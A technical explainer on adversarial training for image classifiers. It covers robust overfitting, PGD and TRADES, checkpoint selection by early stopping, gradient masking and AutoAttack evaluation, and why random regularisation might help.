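# Combining random regularisation with adversarial training to reduce robust overfitting

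## Adversarial training and the places where randomness can enter

Adversarial training aims to make machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. A model can misclassify an adversarial example that looks identical to the original input. At every training step, the method generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to classify them correctly.

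Adversarial training has a drawback, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented on several datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack) keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. They called this robust overfitting. Many proposed remedies add randomness to training, for example by shifting or blending images, adding noise, or switching off some of the network's units. Their effect depends on where in a training step the randomness enters.

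### The objective and the budget

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second problem inside that one:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ restricted to an allowed set S

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. E is the average over images. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the loss on an image, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can produce a large loss on it, including perturbations from attacks not yet invented. For a deep network, training can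 only approximate this maximum, which weakens the guarantee.

In practice the average runs over a finite training set. The search finds new perturbations on every pass, but the underlying images and labels stay the same, and a large network can memorise them.

The set S limits how much the attacker may change an input. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which 8-bit files store as integers from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by at most 8. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall no further than 0, because the result must still be a valid image. Attacks enforce this by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

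This budget limits the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). Some experiments instead limit the perturbation's Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), often to 128/255, or about 0.50. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, far above that limit, so robust accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable.

### One gradient step, then several

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way to search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

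x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇_x L has one entry for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. For example, if three colour values are 120, 200 and 60, with gradients +0.30, −0.002 and +0.01, then FGSM with ε = 8/255 changes them to 128, 192 and 68.

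Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise is much less harmful. If each input independently moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the expected shift is zero, and with weights of equal magnitude its typical size is only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the worst-case shift is about 55 times as large as the typical random shift.

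In a control experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network without any defence classified 10.6% of the FGSM examples correctly. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave 13.8% or 9.6%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training gave 82.1%. Random noise therefore cannot replace the search for adversarial examples, and the serious proposals keep that search and add randomness around it.

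For a linear model FGSM finds the exact worst case. In a deep network the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens eight levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move each entry of δ by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
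3. Clip each entry back to the range from −ε to ε, and clip the image to valid colour values.
4. Repeat the second and third operations K times, then train the model on x + δ.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and limited the offset to 8 in either direction, on the 0–255 scale. If a colour value started at a random offset of −3 and its gradient stayed positive, the offset would move through −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, then be clipped from 9 to 8 and stay there. If the gradient changed sign halfway, the offset would reverse direction, which cannot happen in FGSM's single step.

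The weight update treats the finished perturbation δ as a constant and lowers the loss at x + δ in the usual way. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Adversarial training of neural networks meets neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. With seven attack steps per weight update, adversarial training needs eight gradient computations for every one in ordinary training.

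Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. These 2017 results are useful here mainly because they show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Networks trained only on FGSM examples at this budget had no robustness to PGD. Networks can also lose their robustness abruptly partway through single-step training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

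### TRADES and its weighting parameter

Most later work starts either from this PGD recipe or from TRADES, a method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors under attack into two groups: images that the model gets wrong even without an attack, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where a permitted change can push them across. The training loss has a term for each:

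L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_x′ L(f(x), f(x′)), with x′ within ε of x

The left term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right term penalises any difference between the model's output on the clean image, f(x), and its output on the attacked image, f(x′), without using the correct label. The weight 1/λ, which later papers often write as β, sets how much clean accuracy training may give up for stable outputs.

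Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points on a line whose label alternates every ε. The perfect classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, since every point has a neighbour of the other class within reach. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. Real images are less perverse, but the trade shows up in measurements with a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10, under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

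| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight in TRADES increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds about 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and loses 5. A regulariser that raises robust accuracy by two points and lowers clean accuracy by two may therefore be no better than a larger TRADES weight, so comparisons need to include both accuracies.

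### Five places for randomness in a training step

Adversarial training has used randomness from early on. Mądry and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped their CIFAR-10 images and started every attack from a random point. The open question is what more randomness adds and how this depends on where it enters.

Randomness can enter the image before the attack begins. Padding-and-cropping adds a border, usually 4 pixels wide, and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window, which shifts the picture slightly. Cutout covers a randomly placed square with a uniform colour. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, use a 16 × 16 pixel square filled with the dataset's mean pixel values. They found that changing the image after the attack worked significantly worse, because pasting or masking destroys part of the perturbation δ and the model trains on a weaker attack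 than the budget allows. When the transformation comes first, the attack works on the transformed image T(x), and the model trains on T(x) + δ.

Nearly every PGD recipe starts the attack from a random point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that it reached many distinct endpoints with very similar losses. A random start thus seems to change which perturbation the model trains on more than how much that perturbation raises the loss. TRADES needs a random start because its attack compares the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. At the clean image these outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so an attack that started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, to the starting point.

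Mixing methods change both the image and its label. MixUp blends two training images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same ratio, so an image may be labelled 90% cat and 10% truck. CutMix replaces a random rectangle of one image with the matching part of another and weights the two labels by area. In the settings Rebuffi and colleagues use, the default MixUp ratio mostly keeps the blend close to one of the originals, while the CutMix patch is equally likely to cover any share of the image. To combine these methods with TRADES, they replace x and y with the mixed image and label, and compare the model's outputs on the mixed image with and without the attack.

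Inside the network, randomness can act on activations or on weights. Dropout, the best-known case, switches off randomly chosen units during training. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training requires choosing whether the same units stay off throughout the attack and the weight update that follows. If the units change at every attack step, each gradient comes from a slightly different network, which makes the search for an adversarial example noisier.

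The randomness described so far can stop when training ends, but some defences stay random when the model makes predictions. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, study classifiers that randomly transform an input several times and average the resulting class probabilities. An attacker must choose a perturbation without knowing which transformations will be applied, which changes the optimisation problem the attacker has to solve.

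### Average of the worst cases, worst case of the average

When random transformations and worst-case perturbations meet in one objective, their order matters. Training can draw a transformation T, find the worst perturbation for that version of the image, and average over many draws:

E_T [ max_δ loss(T(x) + δ) ]

Or it can look for one perturbation that does the most damage on average over all the transformations:

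max_δ E_T [ loss(T(x) + δ) ]

In an example with invented losses, two transformations are equally likely, say a left shift and a right shift, and the attacker has only three perturbations to choose from.

| Perturbation | Loss after left shift | Loss after right shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the attacker can attack each version separately, it uses A after the left shift and B after the right shift, for a worst-case average of (2.0 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8. If it must use one perturbation for both versions, its best choice is C, at 1.3, although C is not the worst perturbation for either version.

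The shared attack never achieves a higher average loss than attacking each transformation separately. For any shared perturbation, the loss under each transformation is at most the maximum for that transformation, so the average loss is at most the average of those maxima. The two averages are equal only when a single perturbation is the worst for almost every transformation.

The separate attacks are therefore harder to withstand, because the model has to resist a perturbation made specifically for each version of the image. Under the shared attack, a model can do well even if every version has a perturbation that damages it, as long as no single perturbation damages many versions. Separate attacks are appropriate if the model will make predictions without randomness, since an attacker then targets one known image. If the model will average over random transformations, the shared attack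 is the realistic one, because the attacker must choose a single perturbation beforehand.

*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared training on one attack shared across nine fixed crops of each MNIST digit with training on a separate attack for each crop. The perturbation is added before the crop, but the inequality still holds because the argument applies to any loss that depends on T and δ. Training on shared attacks gave 95.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.4% for separate attacks and 93.2% for plain adversarial training. The formally weaker attack therefore produced the more robust model. This is less surprising given how the models were tested. Both averaged their outputs over the nine crops, so the attacker at test time also had to find one perturbation for all nine, the same problem on which the shared-attack model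 had trained. Yao and colleagues conjecture instead that attacks on individual crops pull the weights in contradictory directions. The result is weak evidence about a model that classifies a single untransformed image.

The two orders also differ in how much computation they need. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the usual way to compute a shared attack, Expectation Over Transformation, which samples new transformations at every gradient step and averages over them. With ten samples per step, a seven-step attack needs seventy gradient computations. Transforming the image once and then attacking it needs seven. Because training draws a new transformation each time it revisits the image, the average over T accumulates over training without extra computation.

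## Measuring the overfitting and setting the baseline to beat

The robust accuracy at the end of a training run cannot reveal robust overfitting. A model that finishes at 49% may have peaked at 57% halfway through, or it may have climbed slowly to 49% and stayed there. Only a record of the whole run separates the two cases. The usual way to build one is as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled training images as a validation set, and never train on them.
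2. After every epoch (one pass through the training images), save the weights as a checkpoint. Measure clean and robust accuracy on the validation images, and robust accuracy on the training images too. A PGD attack with the training budget is fast enough for this.
3. Compare the checkpoint that has the highest robust validation accuracy with the final one. If robust accuracy fell on the validation images while it rose on the training images, the model has overfitted.
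4. Attack the chosen checkpoint with AutoAttack, a slower and stronger set of attacks, on test images that played no part in the choice.

Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one amounts to early stopping, even if training runs on to the end.

A small validation set is enough to choose a checkpoint. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and held back 1,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint with the best validation score reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best checkpoint by test accuracy reached 53.3%, but choosing it that way lets the test images influence the result. At accuracies near 53%, a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a five-point fall but too large to reliably separate two checkpoints half a point apart.

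Training images alone would not reveal robust overfitting, but a PGD attack on a single training batch exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the model has adapted to a weak single-step attack. Although Lin (2025) argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that both failures come from memorising particular training patterns, they need separate checks.

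### How far robust accuracy falls

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. They started the learning rate, which scales every weight update, at 0.1 and cut it to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs.

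They repeated the measurement on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The table shows accuracies, converted from their error rates. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and the clean accuracy beside it comes from the same checkpoint.

| Dataset and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Fall in points | Clean, best | Clean, final |
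|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |
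| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% | 36.8% |

In five of the six small-image settings, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy would have given an overfitted model.

The ImageNet rows show the largest falls but are the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released models instead of training their own from scratch. The ℓ∞ model started at 33.6% robust accuracy, briefly reached 37.3% and then deteriorated on both adversarial and clean images. Its final figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points across the last five epochs. For the ℓ2 model, the paper gives the budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

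*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) helps to explain why clean accuracy gives so little warning of robust overfitting. It followed individual CIFAR test images through PGD training and TRADES on a ResNet-18, and singled out those that the best checkpoint classified correctly under twenty-step PGD but the last checkpoint did not. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of these images correctly, even though a permitted perturbation could now change its answer.

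The drop in learning rate cannot be the whole cause of robust overfitting, although it looks like the trigger on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust accuracy began to decline before the rate dropped. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate in small steps, linearly, or along a cosine curve. These schedules made the learning curves smoother, but robust accuracy still declined, and every peak was lower than with the sudden drop. A larger network also overfitted. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but this was still a fall of seven points from best to final.

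### The TRADES rerun

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, and other researchers took this as a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues reran the public TRADES code with the longer learning-rate schedule of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy peaked at 55.0% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training, measured under a slightly stronger PGD attack than the original.

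They then also used the best checkpoint for plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the original twenty-step attack, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, above the published TRADES result. Under the stronger attack it scored 56.8%, against 55.0% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was also higher, at 86.1% against 84.1%.

The public TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76, almost exactly when robust accuracy peaks. The published method thus implicitly included early stopping, so comparing it with a PGD model from the end of training makes the benefit of early stopping look like a benefit of the TRADES loss. All these peak accuracies are somewhat optimistic because the checkpoints were chosen on the test set, but the bias applies to both methods.

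### Why early stopping became the baseline

Rice and colleagues then tried to prevent the fall with standard remedies for overfitting. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. Cutout and MixUp change the training images. The last remedy adds 500,000 unlabelled images after an ordinary classifier has assigned them labels. All runs used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table shows each penalty and augmentation at its best setting.

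| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, final | Fall in points | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% | 8.8 | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 | 81.0% | 76.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 6.9 | 82.8% | 77.0% |

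For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint chosen using the validation images. The paper lists the fall for the ℓ2 penalty as 55.2, a misprint that repeats the final error rate; the correct figure is 8.8 points. A second table in the appendix gives a final accuracy of 48.6% for this penalty but still lists the difference as 8.8, which fits only the 44.8% in the main text.

Cutout and MixUp narrowed the gap between best and final robust accuracy to between two and three points. The table has no full run of this ResNet-18 without a remedy, so the closest comparison is the Wide ResNet, which lost 8.2 points. But Cutout and MixUp peaked at 53.3% and 53.7%, hardly different from the 53.3% reached without them. The ℓ1 penalty lowered the peak by about two points.

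A narrow gap between training and test accuracy can be a bad sign. Strong enough weight penalties closed the gap because the network could no longer fit the training images well, so the two accuracies matched at a lower level of robustness. Cutout and MixUp had a similar problem, leaving the overfitting in place at weak settings and holding back learning at strong ones.

Early stopping became the baseline because it captures peak robust accuracy without changing the training method, and it needs only a few held-out images and some extra evaluation. A regulariser that merely stops the later decline offers no advantage over a saved checkpoint. To be worth using, it has to produce a better checkpoint than early stopping finds without it.

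Only the extra images clearly did so, with a best robust accuracy of 59.8%. Their 6.9-point gap also had a different cause. Robust accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch rather than declining steadily, so choosing a good checkpoint mattered even though the model was not overfitting severely.

Regularisation looks slightly better when clean accuracy is also considered. At its best checkpoint, Cutout matched the robust accuracy of early stopping with 1.8 points more clean accuracy, and the ℓ2 penalty gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness. Each figure comes from one checkpoint of one run, and the penalties and augmentations had several settings to choose from, so the advantage may be partly luck. Still, the finding that nothing improved on early stopping without extra data applies to robust accuracy. It remained disputed whether other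 image transformations, such as those AutoAugment selects automatically, can raise peak robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting in newer experiments

Researchers still observed the effect in 2025 and 2026. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four budgets on CIFAR-10. The decline was comparatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets such as 8/255.

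Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, extended the evidence to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They trained five networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser for adversarial training, robust accuracy fell in all five, while clean accuracy rose:

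| Network | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.81% | 41.73% | 78.60% | 82.37% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 44.11% | 37.23% | 80.02% | 82.50% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 41.12% | 39.17% | 75.98% | 83.62% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 30.97% | 26.15% | 64.65% | 71.64% |
| ViT-L (larger transformer) | 34.26% | 25.61% | 70.15% | 72.32% |

The optimiser greatly affected the size of the fall. With Muon, which balances each weight update across directions, ViT-B's robust accuracy fell from 30.36% to 19.93%, but the larger Wide ResNet's did not decline. With sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at slightly perturbed weights, robust accuracy stayed level on both networks that Yan and colleagues tested. On Wide ResNet-34-10, SAM's best checkpoint also had about two points more robust accuracy than SGD's. On ViT-B, it had almost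 three points less robust accuracy and 13 points less clean accuracy, so stable robust accuracy again did not mean a better model.

Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using a small validation subset, which they acknowledge may bias the results. They also don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs. The exact size of each fall is therefore uncertain, but checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain a consistent decline across five networks.

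Some newer methods nearly eliminate the decline. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with ReBAT had an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.72% at its best checkpoint and 50.70% at the end. With the paper's own method, RPAT++, accuracy fell from 51.00% to 50.71%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports no robust overfitting with BETA-AT, which treats the attack and the weight update as a two-level optimisation problem. BETA-AT had a large lead over older methods at the last checkpoint and performed comparably to them at the checkpoints chosen by early stopping. It therefore makes the last checkpoint safe to use, but adds little for anyone who already saves the best one.

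### When the attack itself fails

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. Gradient masking makes this problem worse because the model's gradients no longer guide the attack towards adversarial examples, so the model appears robust while remaining vulnerable.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can cause this effect: including an operation without a usable gradient, randomising the input or network so that the gradient changes between evaluations, or passing the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes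 or explodes. Random regularisation produces noisy gradients at test time only if the randomness stays on. If the model will make predictions without the randomness, evaluators should switch it off before the attack.

A working gradient attack should beat a cruder search, and a larger budget should never make it less successful. These results therefore suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
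- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Robust accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.
- Some robust accuracy remains with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the image altogether.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the black-box result as a particularly strong indication. However, a model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They were concerned that other researchers had begun to use the list as sufficient proof of robustness for networks with injected noise.

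High confidence alone can also cause masking. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. As p approaches 1, this gradient approaches zero. If a model gives three classes the scores 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is correct, p is about 0.95 and PGD has a gradient to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all the model's decisions unchanged, but the computer now rounds p to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD can no longer move, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

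Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

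DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the DLR loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

Their second change is to adapt the step size during the search. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points, it checks whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss and whether the best loss so far has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found. Across the deterministic ℓ∞ models that Croce and Hein tested, the strongest ordinary PGD variant with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same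 loss lowered this to 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with DLR lowered it to 48.53%. On these models, changing the loss therefore reduced robust accuracy much more than changing the step size did.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that steers the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
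- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

The last attack uses no gradients, so it can still succeed when gradient masking defeats the others. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, the difference exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed for a particular defence may be stronger.

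### How a weak measurement picks the wrong checkpoint

The reliability of early stopping depends on which accuracy is used to choose the checkpoint. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an extreme case in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, the model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Selecting by clean accuracy would have favoured the later checkpoint, which had lost most of its robustness.

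The single-step attack used in training would also have been a poor test of robustness. The cosine similarity between its direction and that of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same interval, so the single step no longer pointed towards the perturbations PGD found.

Evaluating with a strong attack can also be misleading if the attack covers only some of the threats that matter. Yan and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-34-20 with Muon against both the usual ℓ∞ perturbations and ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. Between the best and last checkpoints, ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 39.99% to 37.87% and clean accuracy rose by ten points, but ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.68% to 11.10%. They therefore recommend selecting checkpoints by the share of validation images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the intended set.

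PGD is usually adequate for tracking robust accuracy during ordinary multi-step training, but not for reporting the final result. The best ReBAT checkpoint scored 55.77% under twenty-step PGD and 50.72% under AutoAttack. When checkpoints are within a few tenths of a point, their ranking may also depend on the attack. It is therefore worth running AutoAttack on several leading checkpoints with validation images, and keeping the test images for the one chosen.

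### What a fair comparison requires

A new regulariser should be compared with early-stopped adversarial training on the same architecture. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a Wide ResNet raised Rice and colleagues' best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 56.8%, a much larger gain than Cutout or MixUp gave.

Training length needs equal care, because a short schedule can act as hidden early stopping. In single-step training, Rice and colleagues found that 50 epochs with a rising and then falling learning rate ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 46.3% peak of a 200-epoch run. Comparing the last checkpoints of a short run and a long one would mostly measure the effect of the schedule. Some methods also use more computation per epoch. Training with the extra unlabelled images, for instance, took twice as much.

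Both models should be trained and attacked with the same perturbation budget. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, ReBAT with a larger training budget gained only 0.2 points under AutoAttack and lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), even the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each of its benchmarks had 4.6 to 15.1 points less clean accuracy than the median ordinary model.

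The attack must also be identical, including its implementation. When Rice and colleagues replaced the PGD code of Zhang and colleagues with their own, the measured accuracy of both TRADES and PGD training fell by about 0.9 points. The gains reported for many regularisers are no larger than that.

Tuning the baseline is easier to overlook. When Rice and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the first drop, the best robust accuracy of plain adversarial training rose from 53.3% to 54.0%. This was a larger gain than they got from MixUp, even after searching over a range of mixing strengths. A baseline with default settings is therefore too easy to beat. The baseline and the combined method should get the same number of tuning trials, and the settings for each should be chosen on validation images.

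Finally, the comparison needs several random seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the images and the random transformations. The ± values of Rice and colleagues describe variation over the last five epochs of one run, so they don't measure variation between runs. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 0.42 points, and a gain of half a point could easily be chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.19 points, and the same gain is hard to explain by chance.

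## Why random variation might stabilise adversarial training

Random variation can prevent robust overfitting only if it interferes with the cause, and researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame particular training images, others the features the network learns or the shape of its loss surface. More than one explanation may be right, but they lead to different expectations about which kinds of randomness should help.

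### Memorising images the network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces robust overfitting to a consistent group of training images. For each architecture, the experiment trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and compared them at their peak robust accuracy. Under ten-step PGD, all 60 ResNet-18s classified 21,899 of the 50,000 training images correctly, and all 60 misclassified 5,217. The paper calls the misclassified images robustly unlearnable, a label that depends on the network and budget. The larger Wide ResNet-34-10 had 1,559 such images.

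If a network learned anything useful from the unlearnable images, wrong labels on them should harm its performance. In the random-label test, these images had shuffled labels and all the others kept their correct ones. A ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy declined just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images made test performance much worse. The network thus seems to fit the unlearnable images by memorising incidental patterns, whatever their labels.

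This result follows partly from the definition. Images that the network still gets wrong at its peak are the ones it has left to fit, so later training fits them, as expected. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment that replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy deteriorated more as the share of unlearnable images increased.

Another test used distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher model's output probabilities. Across five distillation methods, students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak when the teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images were very confident, but only 0.5 points when those predictions were uncertain. The second teacher may also have given softer probabilities on other images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the unlearnable ones.

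The paper also models mathematically how memorising a few images could weaken robustness on all the others. Each input has several patches, one containing a signal that reveals the class and the rest containing Gaussian noise. A two-layer network can detect the signal in most training inputs, but not in a few unlearnable ones. It first learns the signal it can detect, and inputs with that signal then produce hardly any gradient. The unlearnable inputs still produce one, and the network can lower their loss only by responding to their individual noise. An attacker can then use a memorised noise pattern to overpower the signal in a new input. The robust test error tends to zero when there are no unlearnable inputs, but with a few of them it stays near one half or above, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

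This mechanism fits the earlier finding that the last checkpoint still classifies most of the newly vulnerable test images correctly when they are not attacked. In PGD training, 10.2% of test images lost robustness between the best and last checkpoints, while 3.3% gained it. But the proof imposes the network's blindness by constraining its weights, and it requires the input dimension to be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would each need about 2.5 billion values, but they have only 3,072.

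Random transformations should hinder memorisation because an incidental pattern no longer appears in the same place and form at every epoch. Mild transformations are evidently not enough, since the networks in these experiments memorised shuffled labels despite training with random crops and flips. If a stronger augmentation stopped the decline while the network fitted the unlearnable images as closely as before, memorising those images could not be enough on its own to cause the decline.

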